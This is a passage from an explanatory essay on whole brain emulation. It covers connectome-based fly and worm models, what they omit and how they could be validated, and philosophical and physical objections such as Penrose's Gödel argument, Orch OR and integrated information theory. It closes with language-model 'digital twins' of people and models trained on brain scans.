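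The two maps also differ in ways that probably aren't all biological, because even a "complete" connectome depends on how well software detects synapses. After filtering, the male map has 124 million synapses and the female map has 42 million, though they have similar numbers of neurons. In one important cell type, the software that processed the female map found only about a fifth as many output synapses per cell as an earlier project did.

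### Why recordings leave several answers open

Some errors are easy to find when biologists know how the real circuit behaves. In a living fly, a given smell activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which store associations with smells. In the model of Minnick and colleagues, 68% responded to any smell, and most kept firing after the smell had gone. The main cause was a group of neurons that, in a real fly, excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses. The map doesn't include electrical synapses, and the model treated these neurons' chemical synapses as fully excitatory. Reducing the strength of the chemical synapses to 15% brought the activity into a realistic range.

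A modeller can't determine every synapse's strength by passively recording all the neurons and adjusting the model until it matches. Suppose that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and that C's response is A's activity times one weight plus B's activity times another. While researchers record, A and B always happen to be active together, each at a level of 10.

| Weight from A | Weight from B | C's response when A and B are both at 10 | C's response when only A is at 10 |
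|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | −1 | 40 | 50 |

All three models match the recording perfectly, a situation scientists call degeneracy, but their predictions differ when A is active without B. In the last model, B inhibits C instead of exciting it. More recording wouldn't help unless A and B sometimes behaved differently.

In larger networks, too, different coupling strengths can fit the same recordings almost equally well. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) gives an example with two connected groups of model neurons, where the recorded fluctuations depend on the sum of the squared coupling strengths onto each group and very little on how that sum is divided.

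A connectome helps because it shows which weights are zero, but it isn't enough to identify the correct row of the table, since A and B connect to C in every row. An experimenter who can activate A alone can find the correct row with one measurement, which is why the worm experiment with 23,433 pairs was so useful. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulation experiments covering every neuron in the worm, which they expect to take thousands of hours.

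Nobody could test all 100 trillion synapses in a human brain, so inferring function from structure depends on whether a synapse's appearance reveals its strength. In 2021 Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's strength was proportional to its size. The fly models count synapses but don't measure their size, so they leave out some of the useful information in the images.

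Holler's result covers one kind of connection in one area of the mouse brain. Other kinds may follow different rules, and a connection's size doesn't show how the receiving neuron responds to its combined input. Molecular labels that identify receptors and ion channels could help predict that response.

### What a static map leaves out

Electrical synapses may be the easiest omission to fix. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump has only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, or 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In the model, the signal didn't get through until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to represent the electrical synapse between the two neurons. Better imaging could show where such synapses are.

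**Short-term plasticity** is the strengthening or weakening of a synapse for a fraction of a second to several seconds after use. Fly models omit it and still get feeding and some escape signals right, so some circuits can be simulated without it. Others probably depend on it for timing or for holding information briefly. Standard equations describe the effect and take little computation, but modellers still need the right values for each type of synapse.

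**Long-term plasticity** is much harder to leave out, because lasting memories depend on it. Minnick and colleagues added a simple rule by which a dopamine signal weakened synapses from active Kenyon cells. All 20 simulated flies went to the smell before training, and none did after six training episodes. This suggests that a simple rule can replace the chemistry in at least one kind of learning.

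However, the rule failed in the original network. The flies learned to avoid the smell even when the dopamine signal came without it, because most Kenyon cells were active all the time. They learned a real association only after the researchers corrected the overactive synapses. An error in the present state of a brain model can therefore corrupt what the model learns later. Human memory also involves changes that last for years, including the growth and loss of synapses, and no one has tested rules for these changes in a whole brain.

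**Neuromodulators** can make the same wiring produce different behaviour. A hungry fly responds to food differently from a fed one, and Eon's model has no such states. In the worm, some neuropeptides act within seconds, so modellers can't treat them all as slow background conditions. But the fly pathways that passed their tests did so without any neuromodulators, and a single dopamine signal was enough for the learning experiment. Modellers may be able to represent many of these chemicals by a few quantities per brain region that rise and fall over time. Testing this requires recordings of the chemicals themselves, and current sensors cover only a small fraction of them.

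Opinions differ most about **glia**. In a talk included in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that simulators were ignoring the 80% of cells in the cortex that are glia. In his view, glia contribute to the brain's computation and change shape over time, and there are no adequate models of what they compute. The fly models contain no working glia and still reproduce some reflexes, which suggests that glia matter less for fast responses than for slower ones. This is only weak evidence that a model could emulate memory or mood without glia, and nobody has compared whole-brain models with and without realistic glia.

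Gene expression matters on longer timescales. Drugs that block the production of new proteins can stop animals from forming lasting memories while leaving their immediate behaviour largely intact. A model that runs for a minute can therefore probably treat a neuron's proteins as fixed. A model that runs for days needs at least a rule that reproduces the effect of new proteins, such as one that determines which new memories become permanent, but it might not need to simulate the genes themselves.

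The simulation needs some form of body because movement changes what the brain senses. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with its senses cut off, the fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for a fly with working senses. How accurate the body must be depends on the behaviour. When Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with various motors and springs, the leg still resisted a push in 39 of 40 settings, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second.

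For a human mind, a crude simulated body may be enough for many purposes. People who become paralysed keep their memories and remain recognisably themselves. But their brains still receive hormones, blood sugar and signals from the internal organs. Stress hormones alter mood and memory, so an emulation would need at least a rough model of these hormones to react as the original person would over hours or days.

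### How long could a model with fixed synapses last?

Even with every connection and strength copied correctly, a model with fixed synapses might behave like the original for a few minutes at best.

People can hold a telephone number in mind for several seconds through continuing neural activity and short-term changes in synapses. To remember the start of a conversation after attention has moved elsewhere, the brain must store it in longer-lasting changes. A fixed model could answer questions about its childhood, since those memories were in the scan, but not about what a visitor had said 15 minutes earlier. Meanwhile, the living person's synapses would keep changing, making the person increasingly different from the model.

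Some patients with damage to the hippocampus (a structure needed for forming new memories) have a similar problem: they can talk normally and forget the conversation minutes later, yet their families still recognise their personality. That suggests a model could resemble someone for longer than it could remember new events. The model would be more impaired than most of these patients, though, because most of their synapses still change, and many of them can learn new skills. Neurons also adjust their synapses to keep their own activity within a healthy range. Without those adjustments, small errors could make a model's neurons stop firing or fire uncontrollably. The limit of a few minutes is an inference from how memory works, and nobody has a brain model good enough to test it.

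### How would anyone know that it worked?

The simplest test is to give the model part of a recording and check whether it predicts the rest. Simeon and colleagues (2024) did this with artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms. The best ones predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from this that good predictions over 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks aren't emulations, since they don't include the wiring or what the worm senses. Newer benchmarks also give models the connectome, so they can test whether the wiring improves predictions.

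Prediction of this kind can't detect degeneracy if the new recordings resemble the old ones. A model with the weights 5 and −1 would keep predicting perfectly until the activity of A and B differed. The better test is to stimulate or silence neurons in a living animal in ways the modellers didn't use to fit the model, and compare the animal's responses with the model's. The best-documented result on this kind of test for a whole fly nervous system is Minnick and colleagues' score of seven out of 15 known pathways. Most of those pathways involve a response to one type of input, so even 15 out of 15 would be far from a full emulation.

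Comparing the real network with networks whose wiring has been shuffled makes either test more informative, as long as there are enough shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias used five at each level of shuffling. Even if the wiring made no difference, the real network would have the highest or lowest score of the six about one time in three by chance.

Behaviour persuades audiences more than any other evidence, but it is also the easiest to misread, as the sphinx example shows. It is more useful as evidence when the interface between brain and body is not trained, when networks with shuffled connections fail to produce the same behaviour, and when the model reacts correctly to situations its builders didn't plan for. No current fly model meets all three conditions for more than a few behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten aspects of realism, and none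 scored well on all ten.

A test of personality and memory has to go further, because an emulation could get every reflex right and still lack both. Researchers could teach an animal something unusual, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers it when emulations of untrained animals don't. No emulation has yet passed this test. At the Foresight workshop, one group proposed to find the smallest set of neurons in which it could work, and won $2,000 to write a plan for the experiment. At the same workshop, Randal Koene of Carboncopies warned that small errors accumulate as a model grows, so researchers need ways to measure and limit them from the start. For a human emulation, the equivalent test would have to include private memories that the builders didn't know about, and continue for weeks or months to see whether the emulation learns and changes as a person does.

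## Are there reasons of principle why a computer could not have a human mind?

No known argument shows that a computer couldn't reproduce human behaviour. Whether a computer that did so would be conscious is an open question, but the answer doesn't affect whether anyone could build it.

People often confuse the question of whether human thought can be computed with the question of whether a computer can be conscious. If some part of human thought can't be computed, an emulation will sooner or later behave differently from the person, however much hardware it has. If thought can be computed but computers can't be conscious, an emulation could behave like the person and insist that it has feelings, but it would have none, and switching it off would harm no one.

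### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. He showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would be inconsistent. So if they are consistent, they can't prove it, and the sentence is true.

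John Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds aren't machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books from 1989 on. In outline, it runs:

1. A computer that does mathematics follows some fixed set of rules.
2. If the rules are consistent, they can't prove their own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician isn't following those rules, whatever they are, and no computer can reproduce the mathematician's mind.

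The weak point is step 3. The mathematician can see only that the sentence is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. Lucas knew that he needed consistency, so in the version that *The Mechanist's Challenge* reproduces, he takes a proposed model of the mind seriously only if its maker guarantees that it is consistent. Nobody who built a brain emulation could guarantee that. Its rules would include some 100 trillion synaptic weights, which its builders could copy without understanding what the weights do, and the person they copied has almost certainly believed contradictory things.

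Penrose's own conclusion is weaker than step 4. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. The brain could still run on a procedure that is unsound, or on one that is sound but that nobody could know to be sound. *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* also points out that conscious thought may be only the surface of a much larger activity, so the rules a mathematician reasons by needn't be the rules the brain runs on.

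Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that the mind is superior, but his theorem doesn't rule out the other possibility. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose not fully convincing, although they disagree about where the mistake is.

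Even if the argument worked, it would also have limited practical consequences. A computer can store any finite list of answers, so a mathematician could outdo every possible machine only over an unlimited range of questions, which nobody answers in a lifetime.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to the whole universe in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that any algorithmic theory of quantum gravity would leave some physical truths unprovable. They conclude that the universe can't be a simulation, since a simulation would have to be algorithmic.

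Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a set of rules without proving everything about them. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A computer can still calculate each step, because doing so doesn't require that knowledge. Redden's paper is a personal project, but the point is sound. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that the paper Redden is answering assumes what it sets out to prove, since nobody has measured a quantity that is provably uncomputable.

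Even if Faizal and colleagues were right about the universe, it wouldn't follow that a brain can't be simulated. A brain model doesn't have to reproduce quantum gravity unless quantum gravity affects how people think. They cite Lucas and Penrose for that link.

### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose needed a physical process that no computer could reproduce, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves and that the outcome can't be computed. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located the process in the microtubules that stiffen cells. The theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It gives the time to collapse as

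*t* = *ħ* / *E*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the superposed masses. The more protein takes part, the sooner the collapse. The theory therefore needs superpositions to last until time *t* inside a warm, wet cell. Normally, contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition long before that, an effect called decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would break down. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, those ions would be both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to reveal an ion's position, so the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark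 calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either superposition would last.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, but object that Tegmark analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed that the superposed states lie at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR the distance is about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculate that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Their estimate rises to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only if they also assume that the gel around the microtubules keeps the nearby water ordered.

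In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber find the Penrose–Hameroff mechanism incompatible with decoherence, but they don't think Tegmark's calculations for particular cases rule out every quantum model of the brain.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the theory originally set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, which required about 20 billion tubulins (the protein units of microtubules) to be in superposition together. Since 2014 its supporters have also worked with a time of 10⁻⁷ seconds. The shorter time makes decoherence less of a problem, but it requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, 50,000 times as many. Supporters must also explain how events that occur ten million times a second produce thoughts that take several tenths of a second.

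Some newer experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules, mostly outside living brains. In one, energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, farther than classical hopping easily explains, and the state lasted around 10⁻⁸ seconds. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics cut the distance by 12% to 15%. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a pair of tubulins, so the result is very far from showing a joint superposition of 10¹⁵ of them.

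The evidence from animals is indirect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. Afterwards the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Growing tolerance to the anaesthetic may explain part of this delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added no more than about 40 seconds, but four rats that didn't get the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. The study didn't measure quantum states in the rats. Microtubules also transport material inside neurons and play a part in plasticity, so the drug could have changed the response to the anaesthetic without any quantum computation.

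Wiest (2025) is more confident in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. He also worked on the rat study, and he cites what he calls direct physical evidence of entanglement in living human brains. Ma and Wang discuss brain-scanner signals of this kind that follow the heartbeat. Critics think ordinary pulsation and blood flow could produce these signals, and no independent group has published a replication.

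A rival theory places the quantum states in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, inside small clusters of calcium and phosphate. If this theory were right, calcium with nuclear spin might affect anaesthesia differently from calcium without it. An experiment in mice found no significant difference.

Quantum effects in thought wouldn't by themselves rule out simulation, because a classical computer can calculate what an ordinary quantum system does. But it may need too much memory. In general, an exact simulation of *n* two-state quantum units has to store 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Emulating a brain that relied on large superpositions might therefore require a quantum computer. Only something like Penrose's uncomputable collapse would prevent every computer from simulating the brain, and no experiment has detected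 such a process.

### Continuous values and chaos

A simpler objection is that the brain is analogue. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, but a digital computer stores a limited number of digits, so it can only approximate the brain.

The approximation matters only if the brain uses the missing digits, and noise prevents that. A neuron's voltage varies by about 100 millivolts. If random fluctuations are around 0.1 millivolts, other parts of the cell can distinguish only about a thousand levels, which a computer can store in ten bits. Hagan and colleagues, who don't think classical models of the brain are adequate, add that neurons release transmitter in separate packets, so in their view a purely continuous description doesn't fit the chemistry of synapses.

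Chaos makes the objection harder to dismiss, because small errors in a model of connected neurons can grow. Suppose an error in a brain model grows tenfold every 50 milliseconds. A standard 64-bit number is accurate to about 16 digits, so the rounding error would be as large as the number itself after 16 × 50 milliseconds, or 0.8 seconds. Doubling the number of digits would add only another 0.8 seconds. If brains behave like this, no emulation could follow a person's exact future for long.

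But the person's brain couldn't repeat that future either. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and a spike doesn't always release transmitter. A brain restarted from exactly the same state would soon diverge from its first run because the noise would be different. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the variation that the brain's own noise produces.

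If a person could be rewound 1,000 times to the moment before choosing a drink, they might pick tea 700 times and coffee 300 times. An emulation of that person could also be run 1,000 times from the same state, with different random numbers each time. If it picks tea between about 660 and 740 times, the difference could easily be chance. If it picks tea 400 times, something is wrong with the model. A single run in which the emulation picks coffee and the person picked tea is almost no evidence against the model.

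Weather forecasters face much the same problem. They can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but a good climate model can get the average number of rainy days right.

This answer doesn't apply to every error. An emulation whose synapses are all slightly too strong will behave differently from the person on average, and noise can't justify that difference. The random fluctuations in the model also have to be of the right size and kind. Researchers can't return a person to an earlier state and repeat the same moment, so they would have to compare the emulation with the person over many similar situations.

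The same reasoning applies to a quantum version of the objection. Tegmark describes an argument by the physicist Henry Stapp that the pattern of activity a brain settles into can depend on a few synapses, which can depend in turn on the positions of a few calcium atoms. Quantum chance might decide those positions. If so, the emulation needs random numbers with the right probabilities rather than a prediction of where each atom went.

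### Simulating a mind and having one

Suppose that an emulation works and behaves just as the original person might have. Would it have a mind?

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) defines strong AI as the attempt to realise mental states in a computer rather than merely imitate them. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough for this. He imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. People outside would think that the room contained a Chinese speaker, but Searle wouldn't understand any Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so by the same reasoning it wouldn't understand anything either, even if it were simulating a brain.

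The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The disagreement is over whether having a mind is more like being wet or like adding, and the Chinese room argument doesn't settle it.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. It identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, which it measures as Φ (phi). On this theory, consciousness depends on the hardware's causal structure and not on the software. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a conventional computer would probably divide into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran. According to *Ascribing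 Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this reasoning even to a flawless simulation of a human brain.

According to the theory, an artificial brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious, even if it were made of silicon. A conventional processor uses the same few circuits to update thousands of simulated neurons in turn, so its physical structure looks nothing like a brain's. Neuromorphic hardware with a separate circuit for each neuron might come closer.

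*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) notes two common criticisms: Φ is extremely hard to calculate for complex systems, and its interpretation is speculative. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) cites a more damaging one from 2019, the "unfolding argument". For any network with feedback loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. Integrated information theory implies that the network without loops has no consciousness, even if it gives the same reports of experience. Experiments that rely on what subjects say and do therefore couldn't show whether the theory is right. Supporters accept that two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious, because they think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

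Biological views tie consciousness to living tissue. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, emphasises that neurons have to keep themselves alive, and that this metabolic work can't be separated from the signals they process. A model could include metabolism, but the simulated metabolism would not keep anything alive. Supporters of these views still have to explain why being alive matters for experience when its effects on behaviour can be copied. If metabolism affects behaviour, leaving it out is also a practical problem for an emulation, like any other missing biological detail.

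### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument on the other side in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

He imagines surgeons replacing the neurons in his brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. His behaviour never changes. If the all-silicon brain at the end isn't conscious, his consciousness must have disappeared somewhere along the way. A sudden disappearance would mean that replacing a single neuron ended all his experience, and no known law of nature has such jumps.

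Otherwise his consciousness must have faded. Halfway through, he would be watching a basketball game and talking about the players' bright red shirts while experiencing only a pale pink. He would be conscious and thinking clearly, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes consciousness wouldn't fade at all.

Another version concerns what the experience is like. Suppose a man sees red with his original brain but would see blue with a silicon one. If the replacement happens in ten steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference to his experience. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit for that step as a backup, with a switch between the two. Each time they flipped the switch, his experience would jump between two colours while he looked straight at an apple. But he couldn't notice, because his brain would have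 the same organisation in both positions, and so he would be disposed to say and do the same things.

Searle had already described a different outcome of such a replacement, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in the healthy brain, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips are horrified.

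Other critics point out that the patient's reports can't persuade anyone who doubts that chips can be conscious, because the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has. Chalmers concedes that the experiment wouldn't prove his principle, though he thinks it would be hard to dispute.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen argues that an opponent can avoid Chalmers's conclusion by assuming that conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure. He considers the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. He also points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation, and Chalmers agrees. In that case, the principle wouldn't help anyone build a conscious machine, because no chip could do a neuron's job.

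The argument also covers only chips that each replace one neuron, whereas an emulation would normally run on processors that each handle many. Chalmers addresses this case by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He thinks the experiences would survive as long as the records affected one another as the neurons did. Integrated information theory implies that the experiences would not survive, because the physical causes would have changed. Its supporters therefore have to accept that consciousness could fade or vanish during this process while behaviour stayed the same.

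### If an objection is right

The objections have very different consequences for someone who wants to simulate a person.

| If this is right | Could a computer reproduce the person's behaviour? | Would the simulated person be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding can't be computed (Lucas, Penrose) | Not in full, though routine behaviour might still be possible | No, if consciousness needs the same uncomputable process |
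| Thought relies on ordinary quantum superpositions | Yes in principle, but perhaps only with a quantum computer | Still open |
| The brain is continuous and chaotic | Yes, within the person's natural variation | Still open |
| Running a program isn't enough for a mind (Searle) | Yes | Not merely by running the program |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Not on a conventional computer, but possibly on brain-like hardware |
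| Consciousness needs living tissue | Yes, if the model captures how the biology affects behaviour | No |
| The same organisation gives the same experience (Chalmers) | Only if a computer can reproduce the organisation | Yes, if it does |

Only the objection in the first row would rule out a behaviourally faithful emulation, and it has the weakest support. The views on consciousness are much harder to decide between. An emulation would copy the processes that make a person talk about pain or the colour red, so it would talk about them in the same way whichever view is correct, and asking it whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question.

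## Could a person be simulated without a scan of the brain's wiring?

Language models can imitate some of what a person says without a brain scan. Given a two-hour interview with someone, they can predict many of that person's answers to a survey. They do much worse in situations unlike those the interview covered, and nobody has shown that a model can stand in for a particular person over months or years. These models imitate behaviour, so they can match a person's answers without resembling the person's brain internally.

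### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they answered the questions again, so the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

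To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The study first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. In one condition, the prompt also contains the person's answers to other survey questions.

| How the survey answers were predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency (79.5%) |
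|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |

The last column is the normalised score often quoted for work of this kind, such as the 85% that the first version of the study became known for. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% without any information about the individual, so a score of 85% does not mean that a model has captured 85% of a person. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a model covers. With the interview, a model covers 10.1 of those 20.2 points, or half. Adding the survey answers raises this to two thirds.

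Self-consistency isn't a strict upper limit, either. Suppose someone is unsure about a question and says yes 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised score is 118%.

Most of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The full transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can reasonably infer from what students are usually like that this person probably has no supervisor at work.

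### Where digital twins fail

Companies sell simulations of this kind as "digital twins", and Simile, a startup based on Park and colleagues' work, has raised $100 million. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins on new material. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and put those answers into the model's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

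| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so even random answers score fairly well. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The twins given 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than those given only facts such as age, income and political party.

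The correlation is more revealing, since it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others to a question had twins that also did. The average was 0.20, which is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions for each person. A model that predicts the same popular opinions for everyone can do well on that measure without being able to tell two people apart.

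Peng and colleagues found that the twins were too alike and leaned towards stereotypes. They also represented some social groups better than others, showed ideological biases and made more rational choices than people do. Even their average answers were rough, with about the same error as the average from ten people chosen at random.

Park and colleagues have since looked for the same faults, and their results suggest that better data and newer models reduce them. With demographic facts alone, their simulations agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The spread of answers across people also rose from 70% of the real spread to 87%. But the simulations still exaggerated the effects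 in psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The extra data didn't help in the economic games, where the error with the richest data was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

The two studies differ on how much rich data helps. The newer model may explain part of the difference, and the choice of questions may explain part too. An interview about someone's life covers many of the same opinions and circumstances as the General Social Survey, whereas Peng and colleagues gave people new situations. The newer model's failure in the economic games fits this explanation, because it had to predict what people would do with real money. A copy of a person would constantly face new situations, so the weaker results are more relevant here.

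### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models did.

Centaur receives every experiment as text. In one experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses among four slot machines with unknown payouts. Centaur predicts the first choice from the instructions, then predicts each later choice from the instructions and the choices so far. It therefore starts as a model of people in general and can adapt to an individual only from what that person has already done in the experiment.

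*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a two-step task. The participant picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second stage, where another choice may bring a reward. Some people plan by considering where each option usually leads, others repeat whatever was last rewarded, and many mix the two strategies. When Centaur played by itself, it showed much the same mixture of strategies as people do, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Its average error in predicting people's choices was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People's choices in such tasks are hard to predict, and a model can get the overall pattern right while being wrong about many single choices.

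Critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. Centaur could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also disputes that Centaur applies to all domains of behaviour.

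A missing mechanism matters for copying a person, though it is not in itself a defect if the goal is only to predict choices. A model that has learned the regularities of 160 experiments can't be assumed to be right where those regularities break down. An accurate emulation could be expected to be right there, because the same processes would produce both the old behaviour and the new.

### Models trained on brain scans

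Several groups hope to get closer to those processes by training models on recordings of brain activity. Meta has released TRIBE v2, which predicts a person's fMRI responses to pictures, sounds and language. The company trained it on data from more than 700 volunteers and claims it works for new people without further training. If so, the model must rely mostly on what human brains have in common, which makes it a poor candidate for simulating a particular person.

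Other models start from a particular person's scan. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated signal resembled the person's fMRI recording at rest. In a comparison of 2,018 people, the personal models fitted the recordings 12% better on average than models of a whole group. Each model has 90 brain regions, so a region stands for nearly a billion neurons. Such a model may help explain why two patients' scans differ, but it cannot store either patient's memories.

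The most ambitious plan is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which the university announced on 2 November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*, reported that the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford won't disclose the sum. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

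The project will combine two scanners. A strong type of fMRI locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow, while a helmet of magnetic sensors tracks it millisecond by millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned sets of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes and describe what they experienced, first in one scanner and then in the other. An artificial neural network will then learn to predict both kinds of recording and the volunteers' behaviour.

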